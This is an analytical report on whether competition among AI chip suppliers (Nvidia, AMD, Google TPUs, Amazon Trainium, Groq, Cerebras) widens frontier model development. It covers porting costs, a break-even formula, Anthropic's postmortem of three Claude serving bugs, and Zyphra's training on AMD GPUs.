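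Anthropic gained another source of money in November 2026, when it sold $81 billion of shares in an initial public offering that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares, so Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, enough to cover its commitments for almost 14 months. Anthropic says that raising money from the public could give it more freedom to choose equipment and lenders, since suppliers' money usually comes with an obligation to use their chips.

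### Chips of their own

OpenAI presented its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026 and planned to start using it by the end of the year. It designed the chip with Broadcom in nine months, partly by using AI to automate manual engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026).

Anthropic confirmed in August that it also plans to develop a chip, though it was still hiring chip designers. It wants to design the chip alongside the models that will run on it, so that it doesn't pay for memory or circuits those models don't need. SiliconANGLE expects the chip to be for inference, like Jalapeño, and reports that Anthropic may have Samsung manufacture it. Using Samsung's factories could increase the supply of chips if TSMC's stayed fully booked.

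Designing its own chip saves a developer money only if it uses many of them. Suppose a design costs $500 million and saves $5,000 per chip compared with buying from Nvidia. The developer would need to use 100,000 chips to break even. OpenAI, with plans for 10 gigawatts, would easily exceed that number, but a company that needs only 10,000 chips would lose $450 million. Automated design could lower the threshold, but a small buyer would still have to persuade a chip manufacturer and a memory supplier to take its orders.

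### Did these deals widen the frontier?

Anthropic's rise is the best evidence that Nvidia's rivals can help an independent developer catch up. By the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had about as much computing for research as OpenAI, despite revenue of only $4.6 billion that year. About half of its capacity was Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon wanted a large customer to prove Trainium, and Google and Broadcom wanted one for the TPU, so all three had reasons that Nvidia did not have to offer Anthropic money and capacity.

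It is hard to know how Anthropic would have done without those chips. Amazon might have invested anyway and rented Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic, since a cloud company benefits from having a popular model to sell. Microsoft did much the same for OpenAI, which reached the frontier largely on Nvidia hardware. Anthropic may have needed a rich cloud company without a leading model of its own more than it needed a second kind of chip. Still, Amazon's chip costs the company far less than an H100, so it could offer more computing for the same money.

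The deals narrowed the gap between two strong developers but didn't add a frontier developer. When Anthropic signed for a million TPUs in October 2025, it was already a frontier developer with more than 300,000 business customers and a valuation of $183 billion. OpenAI had been at the frontier for years. Suppliers chose companies that had already shown they could train and sell leading models, so the deals can't show whether a wider choice of chips helps a company reach the frontier.

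A newcomer also couldn't meet the terms of these contracts. Lambda's is the smallest in the table of Anthropic's suppliers, at $41.3 billion over eight years. That is about $5 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue in 2025. A company that can't sign such contracts has to rent capacity at short notice, and even Anthropic paid much more for capacity rented that way in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic paid the higher price for only part of its computing, but a newcomer would pay it for everything.

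Large customers can also reserve capacity before it is built. Anthropic's agreement with Nscale gives it the right to negotiate for a second building on the same campus, and then for a third. Anthropic used this right for the second building in September 2026. Other developers may be able to rent those buildings only if Anthropic turns them down.

Long contracts could help newcomers if the leaders have committed to more chips than they need. Ken Griffin, chief executive of the investment firm Citadel, points out that a GPU costs little to run once it has been bought, so a glut could make rental prices collapse. Anthropic would still owe Broadcom rent on chips it didn't need, and if its leases allow, it would be better off renting them out at almost any price than leaving them idle. A smaller developer whose software runs on TPUs could then get frontier-class hardware very cheaply.

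## How much work does it take to run on several kinds of chip?

A developer that has always used Nvidia GPUs can run some of its code unchanged on TPUs or Trainium, but it has to rewrite the parts closest to the hardware and test everything again. This work costs roughly the same whether the developer then uses a thousand of the new chips or a million, so a large company can justify it far more easily.

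### What changes with a second kind of chip

Researchers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch or Google's JAX. The framework lets them write "multiply these two tables" without spelling out how a particular chip should do it. A compiler turns these operations into instructions for the chip. Kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, take up most of the running time. A large system also needs software to coordinate thousands of chips:

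| Part of the system | What it does | Work for a second kind of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the model as a series of operations | Replace operations that the new chip's software lacks |
| Compiler | Turns operations into chip instructions | Check that the results are right and fast |
| Kernels | Do the arithmetic | Rewrite or retune the slowest ones |
| Communication | Moves partial results between chips | Split the model to suit the new network |
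| Number formats | Set how many bits store each number | Test whether different rounding harms the model |
| Checkpoints | Save the progress of a training run | Rearrange them so that a different set of chips can load them |
| Fault handling | Finds failed chips and restarts the job | Learn how the new chips fail and rehearse recovery |
| Scheduling | Assigns jobs to chips | Keep track of which models run well on which chips |

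A kernel that is fast on one chip can be slow on another, even when the same company designed both. AMD's MI355X has 32 active compute units on each of its processor dies, while the older MI300X has 38, according to Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026). If a kernel splits a job into 64 equal pieces, a die with 32 units finishes it in two full rounds. A die with 38 units also needs two rounds, but 12 units are idle in the second, which wastes about 16% of the die's capacity. An AMD engineer said the company chose 32 partly because a power of two makes work easier to divide.

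The links between chips differ too. In an Nvidia or AMD rack, 72 GPUs exchange data through shared switches. In a TPU pod, each chip connects directly to a few neighbours, and data for a distant chip passes through the ones in between. Splitting a model in a way that suits the rack could leave many TPUs waiting for data.

Number formats can also tie a model to a chip. AMD's MI355X handles 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones and twice as fast as 8-bit ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* (2025). Six bits can represent 64 different values and four bits only 16, so a developer might choose 6-bit numbers on this chip to get more precision without losing speed. To move the model to a chip with slower 6-bit arithmetic, the developer would have to accept the lower speed or use fewer bits and check whether the model's answers got worse.

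### CUDA and its alternatives

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its GPUs. It includes a compiler, libraries of ready-made kernels and debugging tools. *AMD unveils big AI ambitions and glimpse into chip industry’s future* (Albergotti, 2025) described software as Nvidia's biggest competitive advantage, since much of the AI industry trains its models with CUDA. Many researchers never write CUDA code but still depend on it, because PyTorch uses Nvidia's libraries whenever it runs on an Nvidia GPU.

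AMD's equivalent of CUDA is ROCm, which is open software. AMD warns that the two platforms' tools "are not directly interchangeable", according to Hindustan Times. AMD's HIPIFY program translates some CUDA code, but a translated kernel may give the right answer and still be slow, because it divides the work in a way that suits Nvidia's chip. TPUs and Trainium differ more from Nvidia's GPUs than AMD's chips do, so a developer usually has to rethink a custom kernel for them rather than translate it.

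### Why training is harder to move than inference

To move inference, a developer runs a finished model on the new chips. One copy of the model may need only tens of chips. The developer can send the same prompts to the old and new systems and compare the answers. If they look right, it can move 1% of its customers' requests to the new chips, then 10%, and switch back if something goes wrong.

A large pretraining run needs thousands of chips working in sync, and one failure can stop them all. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a run on 10,000 chips would have five or six failures a day. Fault handling that works well enough for inference could therefore make training impractically slow.

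Errors in training can also build up. Each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so a slightly wrong kernel can damage a model gradually. Comparing the run with one on Nvidia GPUs may not help much, because tiny rounding differences make even two healthy runs drift apart. If a developer notices a problem after two weeks and has to go back to an old checkpoint, it can lose a lot of paid computing time. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour for an H100, two weeks on 10,000 chips would have cost about $7.9 million.

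Reinforcement learning needs both kinds of work. A developer can generate the model's attempts on one kind of chip and update the parameters on another, which avoids moving the hardest part. But the update depends on how likely the model was to produce each attempt, and the two chips may calculate slightly different probabilities. The developer has to correct for the difference or make sure it is too small to matter.

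### Three faults in Claude

Inference can go wrong too, even for an experienced developer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some users got worse answers from Claude in August and early September 2025. Anthropic was serving Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and aimed for the same quality on all three. It traced the problem to a routing error, a bad setting on its TPU servers and a bug in the TPU compiler.

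The routing error was unrelated to the kind of chip. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system spread requests across servers greatly increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some got many poor answers in a row because follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were barely affected. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of the total on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

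Anthropic put the bad setting on its TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to characters that made no sense in context, so an answer to a question in English might contain Thai script, and some users got code with obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic didn't publish the share of requests affected by this fault or by the compiler bug.

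The compiler bug was the hardest to find. Claude produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. The code calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, XLA, ran some steps in 32 bits to save time.

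A simplified example shows how such a mismatch can lose a token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.3010, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.3008. If one step records the highest probability as 0.3010, and another uses the rounded value but keeps only tokens that reach 0.3010, it drops the most likely token.

In late August 2025, Anthropic corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the TPU code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens that sometimes gave completely wrong results. The method failed only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests in a batch. Turning on the debugging tools could also change the result.

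Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though its engineers couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4. They switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's usual tests missed the three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other.

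According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), much of the outside reaction was about the difficulty of running a service on three hardware platforms. That reaction is only partly fair, because a developer with one kind of chip could have made the same routing error, and one that used only TPUs could have hit the same compiler bug. But either developer would have had fewer combinations of hardware and software to search through, and fewer to test before each change.

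### When a second kind of chip pays for itself

Suppose a developer spends S dollars a year on computing. It could move a share m of its work to a second kind of chip that does the same work at a discount d, but keeping its software running on both would cost F dollars a year. Moving pays if:

S × m × d > F

Suppose F is $50 million, enough to pay 100 engineers at $500,000 each. If the discount is 30% and the developer moves half its work, it saves 15% of its computing spending, so it has to spend at least $333 million a year to break even.

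| Change from the example | Break-even spending per year |
|---|---|
| None | $333 million |
| Fixed cost of $100 million | $667 million |
| Fixed cost of $10 million | $67 million |
| Discount of 15% | $667 million |
| Discount of 45% | $222 million |
| 20% of the work moved | $833 million |
| 80% of the work moved | $208 million |

The discount has to be measured per unit of finished work rather than per chip-hour. If the new chip costs 30% less per hour but the developer's kernels run on it at only 80% of their speed on the old system, the real discount is 12.5%, and the break-even point rises to $800 million. At 70% of the old speed, the developer saves nothing. Developers with the best kernel engineers therefore get the biggest discount from the same chip at the same price.

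The difficulty of moving training limits m. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to Downing. If a developer with the same split could move only the work of serving customers, it would need to spend about $617 million a year to break even.

Anthropic spent on computing at a rate of $17.9 billion a year in those six months, far above any of these thresholds. With the original assumptions, a developer of that size would save about $2.7 billion a year by spending the $50 million. A developer that spends $100 million a year on computing would save $15 million, which is $35 million less than the work would cost, so it would stay with Nvidia. The large developer would then get about 17% more computing per dollar than the small one, even if chip sellers offered both the same prices.

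Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson thinks the effort and investment may not be worthwhile for smaller companies, according to Mint. Anna Wu, founder of Floodlines Research, says moving away from Nvidia is slow and costly, according to Hindustan Times.

The formula leaves out some benefits. Mint reports that Ashish Nadkarni, an analyst at the research firm IDC, thinks using several kinds of chip also makes Anthropic less vulnerable to changes in Nvidia's supply. When GPUs are sold out, a developer might use other chips even without a discount, because the alternative is to have no chips. Being able to switch may also help it negotiate a better price on the GPUs it still buys. If that took 5% off the GPU half of its bill, the break-even point in the example would fall from $333 million to $286 million.

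A newcomer with no existing software can also build everything for TPUs from the start, a case the formula doesn't cover. It then pays to support only one platform, but depends on Google much as others depend on Nvidia.

### How much easier is porting becoming?

Suppliers have good reason to make switching chips easier. According to Hindustan Times, Amazon says that common tools such as PyTorch run on Trainium "without modification". PyTorch also runs on TPUs. If this works well, a developer with a fairly standard model can keep most of its code, but it still has to replace any custom CUDA kernels, and the unmodified code may run slowly.

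A company that only wants to serve a popular open-weight model may be able to use a version that someone else has already adapted to its chips. According to NDTV Profit's account of Michael Cembalest's paper for J.P. Morgan, Google's TPUs compared well with Nvidia's GB300 at most tested speeds when running Qwen 3.5, a large Chinese open-weight model. So good TPU software already exists for at least one such model.

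Suppliers also do some of the work for their largest customers. OpenAI and AMD are tuning OpenAI's models for AMD's newest GPUs with Triton, OpenAI's language for writing kernels, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). Anthropic and AMD plan to use Claude to tune Anthropic's workloads and speed up ROCm's development. Since ROCm is open, smaller developers should get some of the general improvements for free, though not the kernels Anthropic keeps for its own models.

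According to Cembalest's paper, an AI developer told J.P. Morgan that getting models to run on AMD GPUs now took three days, down from 6 to 12 months a year earlier, because newer AI models did the engineering. J.P. Morgan expects this to weaken Nvidia's advantage from CUDA.

*Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports an almost identical claim from Anthropic, so Anthropic is probably the unnamed developer. If it is, the two reports are one piece of evidence. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model wrote nearly all the kernels.

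The three days covered prompt processing for one model on one kind of AMD chip. Prompt processing is the part of inference in which a model reads the user's input before writing an answer. The claim doesn't cover generating the answer, serving millions of customers reliably or training. Anthropic also had engineers and tests from three other platforms to build on, which a first-time user of AMD's chips would lack. It has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude as a tool for programmers and has a partnership with AMD.

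Results were more modest in a measured test of GEAK, AMD's AI system for writing kernels. According to Downing, it got 19 of 30 kernels right, and its code ran at 0.92 times the speed of experts' versions. In the example, that 8% loss of speed would cut a 30% discount to about 24% and raise the break-even point to $418 million. The 11 failures matter more, because somebody has to find them and write those kernels another way. A newer model such as Mythos Preview may well do better, but Anthropic's three-day figure measures how long the work took, not how many kernels were right.

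If AI cut the yearly fixed cost from $50 million to $5 million, the break-even point would fall from $333 million to $33 million, which many more companies could reach. A smaller reduction seems more likely for now. If writing kernels accounts for $20 million of the fixed cost and AI removes nine tenths of that, $32 million would remain, mostly for testing, communication, fault handling and other work, and the break-even point would be $213 million.

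Testing may be the hardest part of this work to reduce. The approximate method that failed in Claude came from specialists at Google, and it worked for most batch sizes. Someone given hundreds of AI-written kernels would have to check each one for the same kind of rare failure. AI can help write those tests too, but a small company may not have an engineer who can tell whether they are good enough.

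Nvidia's customers can use the same AI tools to write faster CUDA kernels. If their GPUs then do more work per hour, rival chips have to become cheaper or faster to keep the same discount per unit of work.

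## Have smaller developers trained strong models on chips other than Nvidia's?

A new developer can avoid most switching costs by writing its software for a chip other than Nvidia's from the start. The American start-up Zyphra has pretrained language models entirely on AMD GPUs, and another, Essential AI, has trained one on a mix of TPUs and AMD GPUs. Their models do well for their size but are far from the frontier. The largest took less than half a percent of the computing to train that was used for Grok-3, which xAI trained on Nvidia GPUs and released in February 2025.

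### What would count as widening

The most direct evidence that chip competition widens frontier development would be a developer outside the five largest that pretrained a near-frontier model from scratch on rival chips and could not have afforded the same run on Nvidia GPUs. A developer that could have rented Nvidia GPUs would probably have entered anyway. One that adapts an open-weight model still depends on whoever paid for the original training. Chinese developers are a separate case because export controls limit which Nvidia chips they can buy.

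Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model as near the largest training run if it used more than a tenth as much computing. A fixed threshold would soon be a poor measure of which models are near the frontier. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used over 10²⁶ operations in training. Epoch AI's median projection is that about 30 models will have passed that mark by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, but that only 11 models from 2030 will have used more than a tenth of the computing of the largest run. A newcomer that matches Grok-3 in 2029 will therefore be years behind the leaders.

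### Zyphra's models on AMD GPUs

Zyphra released ZAYA1-8B in May 2026. It has 8.4 billion parameters but uses only 0.76 billion of them for each token, because every layer sends the token to one of 16 groups of parameters, known as experts. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, which gives these estimates:

| Model | Chips | Active / total parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
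|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAYA1-8B | AMD MI300X | 0.76bn / 8.4bn | 13.9 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| ZAYA1-74B-Preview | AMD MI300X | 4bn / 74bn | about 18 trillion | 4 × 10²³ | 0.4% |
| Rnj-1 (Essential AI) | TPUs and AMD GPUs | 8bn / 8bn | 8.7 trillion | 4 × 10²³ | 0.4% |

The estimates leave out reinforcement learning and the extra work of processing long inputs, but neither is likely to close a gap of more than two hundredfold.

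Zyphra (2026) gave the cluster's size as 1,024 GPUs, while AMD puts it at 192 servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,536. The cluster may have grown during the project. Even if each MI300X counted as two H100s, 1,536 of them would provide only half a percent of the computing power that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had at the end of 2025.

AMD put the cluster's maximum achievable speed at over 750 million billion operations a second, according to HotHardware's *AMD Zyphra GPU Cluster Gives Birth To ZAYA 1 MoE AI Model*. Running nonstop at that speed, the cluster would need about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

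ZAYA1-8B's test results are better than its size suggests. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives it a score of 91.9% on AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition, close to the scores of much larger models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get that score, the model made 16 attempts of up to 40,000 tokens at each problem, then read the ends of a few attempts and tried again. The other models' scores came from their developers' publications.

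In its announcement, Zyphra compares ZAYA1-8B with "first-generation" frontier reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, released in May 2025. By that comparison, ZAYA1-8B was about a year behind in mathematics and coding. Washbourne and colleagues expect it to do worse at tasks that require many steps with software tools, because its reinforcement learning didn't focus on them.

Some of this skill also came from computing that others had paid for. Worked examples of long reasoning made up 86% of the data in the 1.2-trillion-token stage after pretraining, and 75% in the next stage. Washbourne and colleagues say such examples come from "strong teacher models", so training on them was a form of distillation.

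The claim about AMD hardware covers pretraining and the two later stages that used worked examples. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which added 32 percentage points to the model's score on another mathematics competition, HMMT 2026. The results are therefore good evidence that AMD's chips can pretrain a useful model, but weaker evidence that a developer can carry out every stage of training on them.

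Zyphra has also released a larger model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. According to Zyphra's *ZAYA1-74B-Preview*, the model was behind finished rivals when each got one attempt at a problem, but was competitive when Zyphra counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Zyphra takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning will teach the model to succeed the first time, though it concedes that this isn't guaranteed.

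### What it took to train on AMD

Zyphra adapted its work to AMD's chip in ways that might have been expensive for a company with years of Nvidia code. In *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025) explain that two MI300X GPUs in a server can exchange data at only a seventh of the speed they reach when all eight take part. Nvidia's switches give full speed to any number of GPUs. Zyphra therefore either split a piece of work across all eight GPUs or didn't split it at all, and chose its model's dimensions to suit AMD's fastest routines.

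Zyphra also had a lot of help from IBM and AMD. IBM, which ran the cluster, kept spare servers ready in case of failures. Both companies lent Zyphra development machines before the full cluster arrived, and AMD credits that early work with getting training stable in about two weeks. When one server began to corrupt data intermittently, AMD helped find the fault. A small developer might not get as much help if nobody wanted to use it as a showcase.

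Beren Millidge, Zyphra's chief scientist, says the cluster now regularly runs for 24 hours without interruption. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 equally reliable GPUs would stop about every 22 minutes. Frontier developers also face frequent failures on Nvidia GPUs and have software to recover quickly. Zyphra hasn't had to handle them at that scale. Washbourne and colleagues leave much larger models on AMD for future work.

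### Why Zyphra chose AMD

Zyphra chose the MI300X partly for its memory. Each GPU has 192 gigabytes, so more of a model fits on one GPU and less data has to travel between GPUs. Krithik Puthalath, Zyphra's chief executive, also told HotHardware that the company picks hardware with the best price-performance. Neither company has published what Zyphra pays, so the amount it saved is unknown.

AMD may have invested in Zyphra as well as supplying its chips. LabIndex's *Zyphra*, a directory entry that is hard to verify, lists AMD and IBM among the company's investors and puts its total funding at about $110 million. IBM (2025) announced a multi-year agreement to supply the cluster soon after Zyphra raised money at a $1 billion valuation.

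Zyphra, IBM and AMD all benefit if AMD's chips look good for training. The paper on the first ZAYA1 model has co-authors from IBM and AMD. Zyphra now rents AMD GPUs to other developers, and in May 2026 it offered 15 megawatts of AMD's newer MI355X (Zyphra, 2026). Outsiders can use the released parameters to check the test scores, but they can't check how smoothly the training went.

Zyphra, a company worth $1 billion, could probably have afforded Nvidia GPUs to train its 8-billion-parameter model. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, renting 1,536 H100s would cost about $32 million a year. H100s have less memory than the chips Zyphra used, so it might have needed more of them or a different model design.

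### Essential AI and Safe Superintelligence

Essential AI trained Rnj-1 from scratch and released its parameters in late 2025. The company used both TPUs and AMD GPUs, according to AIgazine, a small news site. Rnj-1 has about as many parameters as ZAYA1-8B but uses all of them for every token, so training it took more than six times as much computing, even on fewer tokens.

Essential AI's *Rnj-1* describes the model as on a par with the best open-weight models, and compares it with others of similar size. The model solved 20.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. It scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper Google model from an earlier generation, but Google had already released Gemini 3 by then. Google, AMD and Nvidia all invested in Essential AI in 2023, so the company had a connection to each of the main chip suppliers.

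Safe Superintelligence is a much richer newcomer. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and it arranged to use Google's TPUs in 2025. It said at the outset that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so outsiders have little to compare with frontier models until then. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, enough to rent Nvidia GPUs on a large scale, so even if it trained a frontier model on TPUs, that wouldn't prove that TPUs had opened frontier development to a company that couldn't afford Nvidia's chips.

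None of these companies passes the full test. Developers often don't disclose which chips they train on, so there could be a better example that outsiders don't know about. But customers with more money and experience are still the main buyers of rival chips. The Los Angeles Times' *Google challenges Nvidia with new chips to speed up AI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said interest in TPUs was particularly high among leading laboratories. AMD's recent gains have been mostly in inference, according to Asianet Newsable.

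### How xAI and Mistral entered on Nvidia chips

xAI is the clearest recent example of a newcomer reaching the frontier. Musk founded it in 2023, and it raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. In between, it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Grok-3 followed in February 2025, less than two years after the company began.

At $20,000 each, those H100s would have cost $2 billion, and the whole system perhaps $5 billion. Halving the GPU price would have saved xAI $1 billion of the $12 billion it raised in 2024. It would probably have spent the savings on more GPUs, but it entered frontier development without that discount. To do so, it needed a large allocation of scarce GPUs, electricity for a huge site at short notice, and investors who trusted Musk with billions before he had a leading model. Few newcomers can get all three, whatever the price of chips.

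Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product. That September they released a 7-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger open-weight models. The founders' reputation attracted the money, and training a small model well let them become known without a frontier-sized budget.

Mistral has since raised far more, but it isn't among the five developers with the most computing power. Zyphra claims that ZAYA1-8B matches or beats Mistral-Small-4, which has 119 billion parameters. Mistral-Small-4 isn't Mistral's strongest model, but the comparison suggests that below the frontier, newcomers using AMD chips can compete with those using Nvidia's.

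Nvidia also invests in small developers. Prime Intellect, which trains open-weight models, raised $130 million in 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Intel, according to SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). If AMD had stayed out of AI, Zyphra might have found a similar backer.

AMD does provide funding that Nvidia would have no reason to offer. *TensorWave raises $350M as AMD funds its Nvidia rival* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMD was one of two lead investors in a $350 million round for TensorWave, a cloud company that rents out only AMD GPUs. Zyphra runs its inference service on TensorWave's machines. Investments like this give small developers more places to rent chips, though Piotr Tomasik of TensorWave says convincing customers to consider AMD was "like chewing glass" for the first two years.

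### Which newcomers a lower price would let in

Training a model near the frontier in late 2026 would cost a newcomer about $270 million, by a rough calculation. If the largest training run has grown fivefold a year since Grok-3, it would use about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026, and a newcomer would need a tenth of that. An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed performs about 400 trillion operations a second, so the newcomer's run would take 116 million GPU-hours at $2.35 an hour.

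Newer chips would do the work for less, but the estimate covers only one successful run. The developer would also have to pay for staff, data, reinforcement learning and the experiments that come first. xAI could have afforded the run at full price, but Zyphra couldn't afford it with everything it has reportedly raised, even if the rental price halved to about $135 million.

A company that can spend, say, $200 million on its main training run could come within a tenth of the frontier's computing if rental prices halved, but not at today's prices. It would have to start soon after the price cut, because growth at the frontier would cancel the saving in about five months.

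## Does competition in inference chips widen training, or only use?

Nvidia's rivals have competed more successfully in inference than in training, and some of the newest chips are built only for inference. More choice of inference chips mainly makes finished models cheaper and faster to use. It can still affect training, because frontier developers do both, often on the same chips.

### How a model produces an answer

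Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The model saves its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recalculate them.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) points out that prefill resembles training. The chip works on many tokens in parallel, and its arithmetic speed often limits performance. In decode, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory for every new token and does very little arithmetic with them. For Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, decode needs about 100 times as much data per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

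Google's new inference chip, the TPU 8i, can read about 8.6 terabytes a second from memory. A model with 100 billion parameters stored as 4-bit numbers takes up 50 gigabytes, so the chip can read the whole model at most 172 times a second. Generating each token requires one full read, so a single user gets at most 172 tokens a second. At that rate, the arithmetic uses about a third of 1% of the chip's rated computing speed.

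Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But each user has a separate cache, so memory bandwidth still limits part of decode no matter how many users share the chip, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

A new chip designer can therefore compete in decode without matching Nvidia's arithmetic speed, if its chip moves data faster. Nvidia's GPUs have left some room for such a competitor because their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their speed in 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold. Data centres commonly run prefill and decode on separate machines, according to *HyPAIC* (2026), so a customer can add decode chips and keep its GPUs for prefill.

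### A few chips or thousands

The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 takes up 397 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Two accelerators with 288 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, with 179 gigabytes left for users' caches. A company can start with a small installation and add more copies of the model as demand grows. The copies don't have to exchange data, and if one fails, the others can take over its requests.

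Pretraining needs thousands of chips working in sync, so Google connects its training chip, the TPU 8t, in pods of 9,600. Its inference chip, the TPU 8i, is connected in groups of 1,152, according to StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. Google can also link more than 134,000 of the 8t chips in one network. When a chip fails, the system brings in a spare and restarts the job from a checkpoint, according to ServeTheHome. A company that sells training chips has to provide this networking and failure recovery as well as a fast processor.

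Some ways around the memory shortage would directly help only inference. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, propose stacking flash memory, the kind that phones use for storage. They estimate that one stack could hold 512 gigabytes and be read as fast as an HBM stack that holds 48. Flash wears out with repeated rewriting, so it suits running a finished model, whose parameters don't change, but not training, which changes them at every step. Training would benefit indirectly if inference chips needed less HBM.

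### The main inference chips

| Chip | Main purpose | Memory per chip | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | Training and inference | 288 GB of HBM | 22 TB/s |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | Decode | 0.5 GB on the processor | 150 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8t | Pretraining | 216 GB of HBM | 6.5 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8i | Inference and reinforcement learning | 288 GB of HBM | 8.6 TB/s |

Groq was an American start-up that designed chips only for inference. In December 2025, Nvidia made a $20 billion deal to license Groq's technology and hire some of its staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026). Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) reports that Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, was among those who moved.

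The Groq 3 is very fast but has very little memory. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would fill the memory of about 2,000 of them, or of four Rubin GPUs. Nvidia therefore sells the chip for use alongside its GPUs, which handle prefill while the Groq chips speed up decode. Racks of Groq chips entered full production in August 2026, according to *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026).

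The deal turned a competitor into part of Nvidia's product line. It may still add to the world's computing power, because Samsung makes the Groq 3 and the chip uses no HBM.

Cerebras, whose plate-sized chips OpenAI has agreed to use, remains independent. In May 2026 it held the chip industry's largest initial public offering ever, according to Mint. Like Groq, it first tried to keep the whole model in the processor's own memory. Language models outgrew that memory, and Ma and Patterson say both companies had to add external memory. AMD plans to combine its own racks with Cerebras chips, much as Nvidia does with Groq's.

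Google's two new TPUs, the 8t and 8i, are less specialised. The 8i has 32% more memory bandwidth than the 8t but a 20% lower peak arithmetic rate, according to figures in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both can run various workloads. He claims the 8i offers 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation, which would cut the cost of the same work by 44%. Outsiders can't easily check this yet, because Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* listed both chips as "coming soon" in November 2026.

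### What the benchmarks show

The best-known comparison is MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons (2026). Chip companies and their partners follow common rules but choose which systems to enter and which tests to run.

In the September 2026 MLPerf inference round, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs came first on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, according to HardverFokusz's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia had tested its GB200 and GB300 chips in systems of 288 GPUs, so AMD's cluster would have needed a score 78% higher than Nvidia's to match it per chip. AMD also beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B, while the GB300 led on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B.

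These results support AMD's claim to be a serious supplier for inference, but they don't show that it has overtaken Nvidia. Nvidia's Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 in the same round. It also draws 2,300 watts per chip, compared with 1,400 for the GB300, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, which means that much of the gain comes with a larger electricity bill.

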